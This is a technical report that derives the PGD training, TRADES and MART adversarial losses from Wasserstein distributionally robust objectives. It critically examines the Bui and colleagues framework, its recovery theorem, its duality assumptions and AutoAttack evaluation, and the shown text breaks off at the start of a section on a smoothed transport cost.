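# Deriving PGD training, TRADES and related adversarial losses from Wasserstein robust objectives

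## What are adversarial training losses and Wasserstein robust objectives?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to keep giving the right label when someone slightly alters the input to fool it. During training, a search procedure perturbs each example to raise the network's error on it, and the network learns from the perturbed copy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network without this procedure to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2%, but fell to 6.4% on test images altered by a one-step attack.

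Distributionally robust optimization developed separately, in operations research and statistics. It picks the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst probability distribution in some neighbourhood of the data. If the neighbourhood contains every distribution reachable by moving the data points at a limited average cost, the result is a Wasserstein robust objective. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, derived three common adversarial training losses from one such objective, and other groups have built related formulations. Even a correct derivation of this kind may not show whether training on the more general objective makes a classifier harder to fool.

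### Classifiers and the perturbation ball

A classifier with parameters θ takes an input x and returns a probability for each of K classes. A neural network does this by computing K scores, the logits, and passing them through the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. Write p(x) for the whole list of probabilities and $p_y(x)$ for the one that belongs to the correct label y. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

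$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

which is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right class and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Ordinary training minimizes its average over the training set.

An attacker who could change the input at will could simply swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so the definition of robustness has to include a limit. The common choice is a ball around each input,

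$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the maximum norm means that no single pixel may change by more than the perturbation radius ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 0.031 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. People can hardly see a change of that size, which is why everyone treats the correct label as unchanged.

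Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst point in the ball is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, the standard component that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. Practical methods therefore use an approximate search.

### The PGD attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the search that most of this literature relies on. The attack begins at a random point $x^0$ in the ball and repeats one update:

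$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x^t), y))\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. Taking its sign discards the size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step α. The projection Π then returns the result to the ball, which in the maximum norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The procedure is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. A single step of size ε from the original input is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which broke the digit classifier above. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels inside a radius of 8, and for MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 inside a radius of 0.3.

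To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of a number of individual images. They found many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence covers only what gradient methods can find, and they granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

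### The losses of PGD training, TRADES and MART

PGD training minimizes the cross-entropy at the worst perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)\Big].$$

For each batch, the attack produces perturbed inputs, and the optimizer then takes an ordinary step on θ using them in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbed inputs as fixed during that step, because at an exact inner maximizer of a smooth loss, the gradient in θ gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. ReLU networks aren't smooth and practical attacks find only approximate maximizers, so the support in practice is empirical. The training loss goes down, and the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

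The original PGD training loss uses only perturbed inputs. *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Song, He and colleagues, 2019) defines the method the same way. Bui and colleagues use the name "PGD training" for a loss that also includes a clean term, $\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y)$, where β weights the perturbed term. The two versions trade off clean and robust accuracy differently, so a gain "over PGD training" depends on which one was the baseline.

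TRADES starts from that balance. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation, into two parts. The first is the inputs it gets wrong even without a perturbation, and the second is the inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The paper also gives an example in which lowering one part raises the other. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate on successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but a perturbation can flip its answer on any of them. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, with or without a perturbation, so its robust error is lower.

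The loss that came out of this analysis keeps the cross-entropy on the clean input and adds a penalty for any change in the prediction within the ball:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, but this report uses β to keep λ for the dual variable below. The penalty does not involve the label, so it also works on unlabelled data. The attack now uses gradient ascent on the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. At the clean input the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which would leave the search stuck, so the algorithm starts from a copy with a little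 Gaussian noise added.

On CIFAR-10, increasing β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, against 47.0% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Song and colleagues trained models with both methods themselves at nearly the same radius and found a smaller gap, 51.0% against 46.2%. TRADES had lower clean accuracy in both comparisons.

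Papers order the arguments of the divergence differently. Song and colleagues put the clean prediction first, as above, while Bui and colleagues and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) put the perturbed one first. The original paper uses a general loss between the two predictions and notes that they can be exchanged. Exchanging them does change the value. For example, if the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the perturbed one is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37 with the clean prediction first and 0.51 with the perturbed one first. The order doesn't matter for the derivation from a Wasserstein objective, because either version is a function of the clean input, the perturbed input and the label.

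MART, short for misclassification aware adversarial training, came from an experiment on which examples matter. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training and picked out the 13% of training images that it still misclassified, together with an equally large set that it got right. They then retrained the network and left one of the two sets unperturbed. Robustness fell sharply when the misclassified images went unperturbed and only slightly when the correctly classified ones did. Their loss accordingly puts more weight on examples in which the network has little confidence:

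$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat x), y) + \beta\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big), \qquad \hat x = \arg\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y).$$

An example that the network assigns to its correct class with probability 0.95 gets a factor of 0.05 on its penalty, and one at 0.2 gets a factor of 0.8. BCE, the boosted cross-entropy, adds a margin term to the ordinary one:

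$$\mathrm{BCE}(p, y) = -\log p_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\big).$$

The extra term grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses β = 6, the value from the original paper.

MART fits the min-max pattern less neatly than the other two losses because its attack maximizes the plain cross-entropy, while training minimizes a different function at the point the attack found. Bui and colleagues had to restate the method to fit it into their framework. In their version, the attack maximizes the divergence. They also compute the boosted cross-entropy on the clean input, whereas Wang and colleagues compute it on the perturbed input.

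### Transport cost and the Wasserstein ball

All of these losses perturb one example at a time, whereas a Wasserstein robust objective perturbs the whole data distribution, so it needs a measure of distance between distributions.

Let z = (x, y) stand for an input with its label, and let P be the distribution of the data. In practice P is the training set, with weight 1/n on each of its n examples. A transport cost c(z, z') is the price of moving a unit of probability from z to z', with c(z, z) = 0. To turn P into another distribution Q one needs a plan that says how much probability goes from each z to each z'. Such a plan is a coupling: a joint distribution γ over pairs (z, z') whose first component follows P and whose second component follows Q. There are usually many couplings, and the transport distance takes the cheapest,

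$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z') \sim \gamma}\big[c(z, z')\big].$$

When c is the p-th power of a distance, the p-th root of this quantity is the p-Wasserstein distance. The cost may also be infinite, which forbids a move. Sinha and colleagues set the cost to a distance between the inputs when y = y' and to infinity when the labels differ, so an adversary can alter an input but not its label.

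The Wasserstein ball with budget ρ consists of all Q with $W_c(P, Q) \le \rho$, and the robust objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(z')\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss of the classifier on one example. Other neighbourhoods of P are possible. One could, for instance, bound the KL divergence between Q and P. But a distribution at finite KL divergence from the training set can only reweight the images already in it, and adversarial examples are new images. A Wasserstein ball contains distributions on points that never occurred in the data, which is why this literature uses it.

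### The dual form

As written, the inner problem is a search over probability distributions, and no one can run that directly on a neural network. Duality turns it into something close to adversarial training:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z')] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z') - \lambda\,c(z, z')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

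The dual variable λ sets how heavily each perturbation is penalized for its transport cost. The supremum inside the expectation is taken over perturbations of a single training example.

The problem splits in this way because a coupling's first component must follow P, but Q can be any distribution within the transport budget. Where one training example moves therefore limits where another can move only through that shared budget. If we replace the budget with a penalty, the objective becomes an average over examples of the loss after moving minus λ times the transport cost. We can maximize this average by choosing the best destination for each example separately. The examples still affect one another through λ, which must be set so that their combined transport cost fits the budget.

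One half of the equality has a one-line proof. For any Q in the ball and any λ ≥ 0, the expected loss under Q is at most λρ plus the expectation of ℓ(z') − λc(z, z') under the optimal coupling, because that coupling's expected transport cost is at most ρ, and maximizing over z' for each z can only raise this bound. The other half uses the fact that the worst-case loss is concave in ρ, which holds because if one distribution is reachable at radius $\rho_1$ and another at $\rho_2$, a mixture of the two is reachable at the corresponding mixture of radii. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) builds its proof on this concavity by applying the Legendre transform, the standard duality for functions of one variable, twice to the worst-case loss as a function of ρ.

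A calculation with two equally weighted examples shows how the multiplier λ divides the budget. Moving the first example by a distance t raises its loss by t, and moving the second raises its loss by 3t. Either move uses t² of the budget, and the average use can be at most 1. For a given λ, the loss increase minus λt² is largest at t = 1/(2λ) for the first example and t = 3/(2λ) for the second, so the average use is 5/(4λ²). This equals the budget when λ is about 1.12. The first example then moves by 0.45 and the second by 1.34, and the average loss rises by 2.24. The right-hand side of the dual also gives 2.24 at this λ.

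Derivations of adversarial losses rely on infinite transport costs, so they need a version of the duality that allows them. In *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved the duality for very general data distributions, under semicontinuity conditions on the loss and the cost. The version in Sinha and colleagues assumes continuous, finite costs. Zhang and colleagues allow any measurable cost, including infinite values, as long as the supremum and the expectation can be swapped. They define zero times infinity as infinity, so a move with infinite cost stays forbidden even when the dual multiplier is zero.

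The inner maximization is just as hard in the dual. For a ReLU network it is still non-concave, so in practice one again takes gradient steps from some starting point. Enforcing the budget ρ also requires finding λ. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by fixing λ in advance, which meant giving up control over ρ.

### Pointwise and distributional adversaries

PGD training uses a pointwise adversary, which may move each example by at most ε and can't transfer unused distance to another example. A Wasserstein ball limits movement only on average over the examples, so its distributional adversary can move some farther than others. In the calculation above, a pointwise adversary with radius 1 would move both examples by 1 and raise the average loss by 2. The distributional adversary raises it by 2.24 because it moves one example less in order to move the other, whose loss increases faster with distance,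 more.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* how this works on images. The distributional adversary makes only small changes to images near the decision boundary and none to images the classifier already gets wrong, which lets it make larger changes to images farther from the boundary. At an equal radius, this adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one, because moving every example by at most ε also keeps the average movement within ε. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier result by Staib and Jegelka that it is strictly stronger.

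The pointwise adversary is the limiting case of the Wasserstein adversary at p = ∞. In the p-Wasserstein distance, a larger p penalizes long moves more heavily, and at p = ∞ the distance is the longest move in the transport plan. The worst expected loss over an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε is exactly the PGD training loss. The connection between the two fields is therefore partly a matter of definition, and any practical gain would have to come from using the Wasserstein formulation beyond this case.

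### AutoAttack and the measurement of robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius. It is an upper bound on accuracy against all perturbations within that radius, because the attack may miss harmful ones. Early papers mostly reported accuracy under PGD, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that those figures could be misleading.

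Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to the fixed step size, which has to be chosen and strongly affects the result. The cross-entropy loss can also cause PGD to fail. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. For one published defence, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

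AutoAttack, their replacement, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy
- the same search on a loss built from differences between logits, divided by another such difference so that rescaling cancels out
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the decision
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image

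An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across the models trained for the maximum norm, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best standard PGD variant on the cross-entropy and 48.5% under the adaptive search on the logit-based loss. When Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but two of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

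PGD accuracy can be misleading when comparing training losses, because a loss that flattens the gradients or shifts the scale of the logits can raise it without making the network harder to fool. Most of these methods also train against PGD. AutoAttack has no settings to tune for each defence, so results from different papers are easier to compare. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed accuracy under AutoAttack for more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

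AutoAttack measures robustness only to the pointwise adversary. Bai and colleagues observed in 2023 that even papers that used a distributional adversary to motivate their training method tested the resulting networks with pointwise attacks. A network trained to withstand a shared budget could in principle have an advantage that such tests would not detect.

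## How are PGD training, TRADES and MART obtained from a Wasserstein objective?

Two groups connected PGD training to Wasserstein robust objectives in 2017. Both wrote the loss as a function of one perturbed input, so neither account covers TRADES or MART, which compare the network's predictions on a clean input and on a perturbed one. To include these losses, Bui and colleagues attached a fixed copy of the clean input to every example. They proved that their framework, unified distributional robustness (UDR), contains PGD training, TRADES and a modified MART as special cases. Their short proof also works for any other loss that takes a maximum over a ball, which limits what one can conclude from it.

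### Two accounts from 2017

Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), compared the pointwise adversary with one that may choose any distribution in a p-Wasserstein ball of the same radius. They proved that for every p from 1 to infinity

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \ell(x', y)\Big] \;\le\; \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q) \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(x', y)\big],$$

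with equality at p = ∞. The inequality holds because the distributional adversary can always copy the pointwise one. For finite p the size of the gap depends on the loss. If the loss rises at the same constant rate around every example, moving some examples further than others gains nothing and the two sides are equal.

Staib and Jegelka also worked out the worst-case distribution for a finite training set of n examples. The adversary moves each input to a single new point, subject to a limit on the average p-th power of the distances. This description holds up to an error that shrinks like 1/n, which arises because the exact worst case may split one training example between two points.

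Staib and Jegelka trained digit classifiers on MNIST with several methods and attacked them with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. Ordinary adversarial training with that same iterated attack had the lowest error, ahead of both of their distributional algorithms, even though the distributional adversary is stronger. They suggested that their algorithms may not have reached the true worst case, or that a network trained against the stronger adversary may have a higher pointwise loss as a trade-off for robustness to that adversary.

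Sinha and colleagues started from the dual form and fixed the dual price λ in advance, which gives the training problem

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'} \big\{\ell(x', y) - \lambda\, c(x, x')\big\}\Big].$$

This resembles PGD training, but the perturbation has no fixed radius. How far an input moves depends on how fast its loss rises compared with the transport cost. Staib and Jegelka pointed out that their problem takes this form when p = 2, the distance is Euclidean, and a penalty replaces the constraint. Of the two accounts, only theirs gives the PGD training loss exactly, when p = ∞.

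In both accounts, the adversary's distribution Q describes where the probability ends up but not where it came from. This is enough for the cross-entropy of a perturbed input, which depends only on the new input and its label, but the TRADES loss also depends on the original input. For example, if two one-pixel images of the same class have brightness 0.2 and 0.4 and an attack moves both to 0.3, Q has all its probability at 0.3. The divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions will usually differ between the two images, but Q alone is not enough to compute either divergence.

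### Triples with a fixed copy of the input

Bui and colleagues duplicate each input before any transport takes place. The example (x, y) becomes the triple (x, x, y), and $P_\triangle$ denotes the distribution of these triples. The adversary may turn a triple z = (x, x, y) into z' = (x', x'', y'), where x' is the movable copy and x'' is the reference copy. With d for the distance between two inputs, the transport cost is

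$$c(z, z') = \begin{cases} d(x, x') & \text{if } x'' = x \text{ and } y' = y,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Changing the reference copy or the label has infinite transport cost, so any plan that changes either with positive probability also has infinite cost. Every distribution Q within a finite budget therefore consists of triples (x', x, y), where (x, y) is a genuine example and x' is its perturbed version.

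In the terms of the previous section, such a Q is itself a coupling between clean and perturbed data. This removes the search for the cheapest plan, because the reference copy identifies the example from which each perturbed input came. The distance is just the average length of the moves,

$$W_c(P_\triangle, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x', x'', y') \sim Q}\big[d(x'', x')\big],$$

and the Wasserstein ball with budget ρ is the set of all ways to perturb the training inputs by at most ρ on average.

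Since Q now holds both inputs, the loss can depend on both. Bui and colleagues define one risk function for each method:

$$\begin{aligned}
g_{\text{PGD}} &= \mathrm{CE}(p(x''), y') + \beta\, \mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y'),\\
g_{\text{TRADES}} &= \mathrm{CE}(p(x''), y') + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'')\big),\\
g_{\text{MART}} &= \mathrm{BCE}(p(x''), y') + \beta\,\big(1 - p_{y'}(x'')\big)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'')\big).
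\end{aligned}$$

In all three, the movable copy appears only in the β term, which the attack is designed to raise. Deleting the clean cross-entropy from $g_{\text{PGD}}$ gives the original form of PGD training, which Bui and colleagues used for their larger CIFAR-10 networks.

The dual form carries over with g in place of ℓ. Any triple with a different reference copy or label has infinite cost, so the inner search runs over x' alone:

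$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P_\triangle,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g(x', x, y) - \lambda\, d(x, x')\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

With the plain distance as the transport cost, the Wasserstein objective doesn't reduce to any of the standard losses, because it doesn't limit how far a single input may move.

### The modified MART

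The original MART maximizes one function in its attack and minimizes another in training, so no framework that takes the worst case of its own training loss can reproduce it exactly. Bui and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in a footnote, calling it slight. For fixed x and y, only the divergence in $g_{\text{MART}}$ depends on x', so their attack maximizes the change in the prediction.

The two attacks can move the prediction in opposite directions on inputs that the network already misclassifies. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the clean input, and one perturbation in the ball lowers this to 0.2 while another raises it to 0.9. The original attack picks the drop to 0.2, because the cross-entropy is 1.61 there and 0.11 at 0.9. The modified attack picks the rise to 0.9, because the divergence from the clean prediction is 0.55 there and 0.09 at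 0.2. The penalty then discourages the network from moving towards the right answer on the misclassified inputs, which MART was meant to give extra weight.

One could instead insert the original MART training function into the framework and maximize it over the ball. The maximum is at least as large as the function's value at the point found by the cross-entropy attack, so the result would be an upper bound on the original loss. This method would differ from both MART and UDR-MART.

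### The recovery theorem

To recover the standard losses, Bui and colleagues cut the distance off at the perturbation radius:

$$\tilde c(x, x') = \begin{cases} d(x, x') & \text{if } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and they set the average budget ρ to the same number ε. Their theorem concerns the dual objective with this truncated cost,

$$F(\lambda) = \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g(x', x, y) - \lambda\, \tilde c(x, x')\big\}\Big],$$

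and the pointwise adversarial loss,

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\sup_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} g(x', x, y)\Big].$$

The theorem is that the infimum of F(λ) over λ ≥ 0 equals M. Substituting the three risk functions for g turns M into the losses of PGD training, TRADES and the modified MART. The equality holds for all network parameters θ, so minimizing either side over θ is the same training problem.

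The proof has four steps.

1. Take any λ > 0. A point x' outside the ball has infinite cost, so the bracket in F(λ) is minus infinity there and the supremum ignores it. Only points in the ball remain, and for these the truncated cost is the ordinary distance d(x, x').

2. Inside the ball the distance lies between 0 and ε, so λε − λd(x, x') lies between 0 and λε. Adding g gives
$$g(x', x, y) \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + g(x', x, y) - \lambda\, d(x, x') \;\le\; g(x', x, y) + \lambda\varepsilon.$$

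3. Taking the supremum over the ball and then the average over the data preserves both inequalities, which gives M ≤ F(λ) ≤ M + λε.

4. As λ falls to 0, the upper bound falls to M. No positive λ can bring F(λ) below M, so the infimum over positive λ is exactly M.

The case λ = 0 needs separate treatment because zero times an infinite cost has no natural value. Bui and colleagues treat this product as zero. The supremum then also covers inputs outside the ball, so it is at least M, and including λ = 0 doesn't lower the infimum. Zhang and colleagues keep the restriction to the ball at λ = 0, so F(0) = M.

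For the limit in step 4, Bui and colleagues argue that a sequence of functions converging at every point of a compact set converges uniformly there. This isn't true in general, but the limit still holds because these functions differ from their limit by at most λε everywhere, as step 2 shows.

### Why the budget never binds

The result is easier to see without the dual. Under the truncated cost, every move the adversary may make costs at most ε, so the average cost of any collection of moves is also at most ε. The adversary can therefore push every example to the worst point of its own ball without exceeding the budget. It gains nothing by moving one example less in order to move another further, so the distributional adversary is equivalent to the pointwise one.

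Blanchet and Murthy proved in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* that the optimal dual variable λ can be positive only if the worst-case plan uses the whole budget. For the finite transport costs they considered, an optimal λ of zero means that the budget is large enough for the adversary to move all the probability to the points where the loss is highest overall. With the truncated cost, it means only that the adversary can reach the highest loss within distance ε of each example.

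The argument requires the budget to be at least as large as the cutoff, which is easy to miss because Bui and colleagues write both as ε. A budget larger than ε would change nothing, but a smaller one would force the adversary to choose which examples to move.

They define the Wasserstein ball with a strict inequality, so a plan that moves every input by exactly ε falls just outside it. Zhang and colleagues note that the strict and non-strict versions have the same value for any positive budget. The adversary can leave a tiny fraction of the probability where it is, which brings the average below ε and lowers the loss by an arbitrarily small amount.

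A transport plan has finite truncated cost exactly when it moves no mass further than ε, so the ball in the theorem is the ∞-Wasserstein ball in different notation. For PGD training, the theorem repeats the equality that Staib and Jegelka proved at p = ∞. Bui and colleagues add the pair of copies, which lets the same equality apply to TRADES and to their version of MART.

The four steps work for any function g of a clean input, a perturbed input and a label, including one that trains badly. The set of allowed perturbations doesn't have to be a ball either. If a loss takes the worst case over small rotations of an image, for example, we can set the cost to zero for those rotations and to infinity for every other change. A Wasserstein objective with this cost is again the original loss.

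Assigning infinite cost to moves is a common way to forbid them in the theory of robust optimization. For example, *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) treats two distributions that may both shift, and uses an infinite cost to obtain the case in which one of them must stay fixed.

Bui and colleagues say their framework also covers adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The theorem holds for any fixed set of weights, so taking the maximum of both sides over weight perturbations preserves the equality. The transport problem still describes only the movement of the inputs.

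### Duality with infinite costs

The recovery theorem relates the pointwise loss to the dual objective. Connecting the loss to a worst case over distributions also requires the duality to hold for a cost that is sometimes infinite. Bui and colleagues present this as a gap they had to fill, writing that the theory of Blanchet and Murthy is valid only for bounded costs. In their appendix, they describe the requirement as a finite cost.

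A cost can be finite everywhere without being bounded, as with the squared distance between two points on a line. Blanchet and Murthy's 2016 preprint allows unbounded costs. It requires the cost to be nonnegative, zero only when the two points coincide, and lower semicontinuous, meaning that the cost of a move never exceeds the limiting cost of moves that approach it. The truncated cost meets these conditions because a move of exactly ε still has the finite cost ε.

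The preprint is less clear about whether the theorem covers infinite values, since it gives the cost's range as the nonnegative real numbers. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) restates the theorem from the 2019 journal version with a range that explicitly includes infinity. The objection about boundedness is therefore mistaken, and the objection about infinite values applies at most to the preprint's wording.

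Zhang and colleagues later proved the dual formula in a setting that allows infinite costs. The formula holds for every positive budget if and only if the supremum and the expectation can be swapped for every positive λ. This condition always holds for a distribution on finitely many points, such as a training set.

Bui and colleagues' own proof uses a sequence of approximations. They replace the infinite transport cost beyond ε with a large finite number n. An adversary whose average transport cost is at most ε can then move at most a fraction ε/n of the probability outside the ball. If the risk function is bounded above, this fraction adds less and less to the expected loss as n grows, so the worst-case expected loss under the approximate costs converges to that under the truncated cost. Bui and colleagues apply Blanchet and Murthy's duality to each approximation and let n go to infinity.

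However, the approximate costs are still infinite when the reference copy moves or the label changes. If Blanchet and Murthy's theorem excluded infinite costs, it would not apply to these approximations either. As written, the proof therefore still needs the theorem to allow infinite costs, a need the approximations were supposed to remove.

For the truncated cost on a finite training set, we can show that the primal and dual values are equal without using the general duality theorem. The adversary's best expected loss is M, because it can move each example to the worst point in its ball and stay within budget. The four steps above show that the dual objective also has the value M.

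### An example with two points

Consider two equally weighted examples on a line. Moving the "steep" example by a distance t raises its loss by 3t, and moving the "shallow" example by t raises its loss by t. The average budget is 1.

Under the cost truncated at 1, neither example can move further than 1, and the budget covers moving both that far. The average loss rises by (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is what a pointwise adversary with radius 1 achieves. Writing F for the rise in the dual objective, one finds

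$$F(\lambda) = \lambda + \tfrac12 \max(3 - \lambda, 0) + \tfrac12 \max(1 - \lambda, 0).$$

This is 2 for every λ between 0 and 1 and larger after that. Zero is among the best prices, as the theorem requires.

With the plain distance as the cost, the adversary can use its entire budget on the steep example. An average movement of 1 over two examples allows a total movement of 2, so the steep example moves by 2. This raises its loss by 6 and the average loss by 6/2 = 3. In the dual, if λ is below 3, the adversary can gain without limit by moving the steep example further. At λ = 3, moving it brings no net gain, and the dual objective is 3.

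The cutoff can differ from the budget. If the cutoff is 1.5 and the budget stays at 1, the steep example moves by 1.5, the shallow one moves by the remaining 0.5, and the average loss rises by 2.5. With the squared distance, which the previous section used for the same two slopes, the average loss rises by 2.24.

| Cost of a move of length t | Steep example moves | Shallow example moves | Optimal λ | Average rise in loss |
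|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, infinite beyond 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| t² | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| t, infinite beyond 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| t | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the cost in the top row reproduces the standard losses. In the other rows, the adversary moves the shallow example less so that it can move the steep one further, and λ is positive because a larger budget would let it increase the loss more.

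### The claim of greater expressiveness

Bui and colleagues infer from their theorem that the UDR versions have a "richer expressiveness capacity" than the standard ones. The family of training objectives is richer, since other transport costs give objectives that PGD training, TRADES and MART do not include, but the network can represent the same set of functions as before. The theorem itself covers only the member of the family that is equivalent to the existing methods.

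Sinha and colleagues fix the dual variable λ, whereas UDR adjusts it during training. Bui and colleagues argue that adjusting λ lets the attack on one example use global information about the others, and they attribute this benefit to the minimization over λ in the problem that their theorem covers. But in that problem λ = 0 (or the limit as λ falls to 0) is optimal for every data set and every network, so λ carries no information about the other examples. The claim can be right only for a different cost, such as the smoothed one that they use in their experiments.

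A larger family of objectives could still contain one that gives better robust accuracy. That objective might generalize better to new images, or it might be easier to optimize with the approximate attacks that people use. Its advantage can't come from being a better objective for minimizing the pointwise loss on the training set, because the standard method already aims to minimize that loss.

Staib and Jegelka argued that training against a Wasserstein ball can improve generalization. Suppose the true data distribution lies within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set, and we train against a ball of radius $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ around the training set. By the triangle inequality, this ball contains every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the true one. The worst-case training loss is then an upper bound on the expected loss on new data under any pointwise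 attack of radius $\varepsilon_2$.

This argument fails almost entirely under the truncated cost. Every distribution in its ball lies within ε of the training images, but a new photograph will nearly always differ from each training photograph by more than 8 brightness levels in at least one pixel, so the true distribution is infinitely far away. With a finite cost such as the plain distance, the argument is valid in principle, but only if the radius is larger than the typical distance from a new photograph to its nearest neighbour in the training set. For natural images that distance is well above the usual perturbation radius, so the guarantee doesn't explain gains at the radii used in practice.

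## What changes when the hard perturbation ball becomes a soft penalty?

With the truncated cost, UDR gives the same losses as PGD training, TRADES and the modified MART, so any new behaviour has to come from a different cost. In their experiments, Bui and colleagues replaced the infinite cost outside the perturbation ball with a steep but finite one. In principle, the distributional adversary can then perturb one example more by perturbing another less. At their settings, solving the objective exactly would give losses very close to the standard ones. Their training algorithm departs from the objective in several ways, and these departures probably matter more than the softer cost.

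### The smoothed cost

A gradient-based attack can't use the truncated cost outside the ball, where it is infinite and has no slope to follow. The smoothed cost is the same inside the ball and rises in a straight line outside it:

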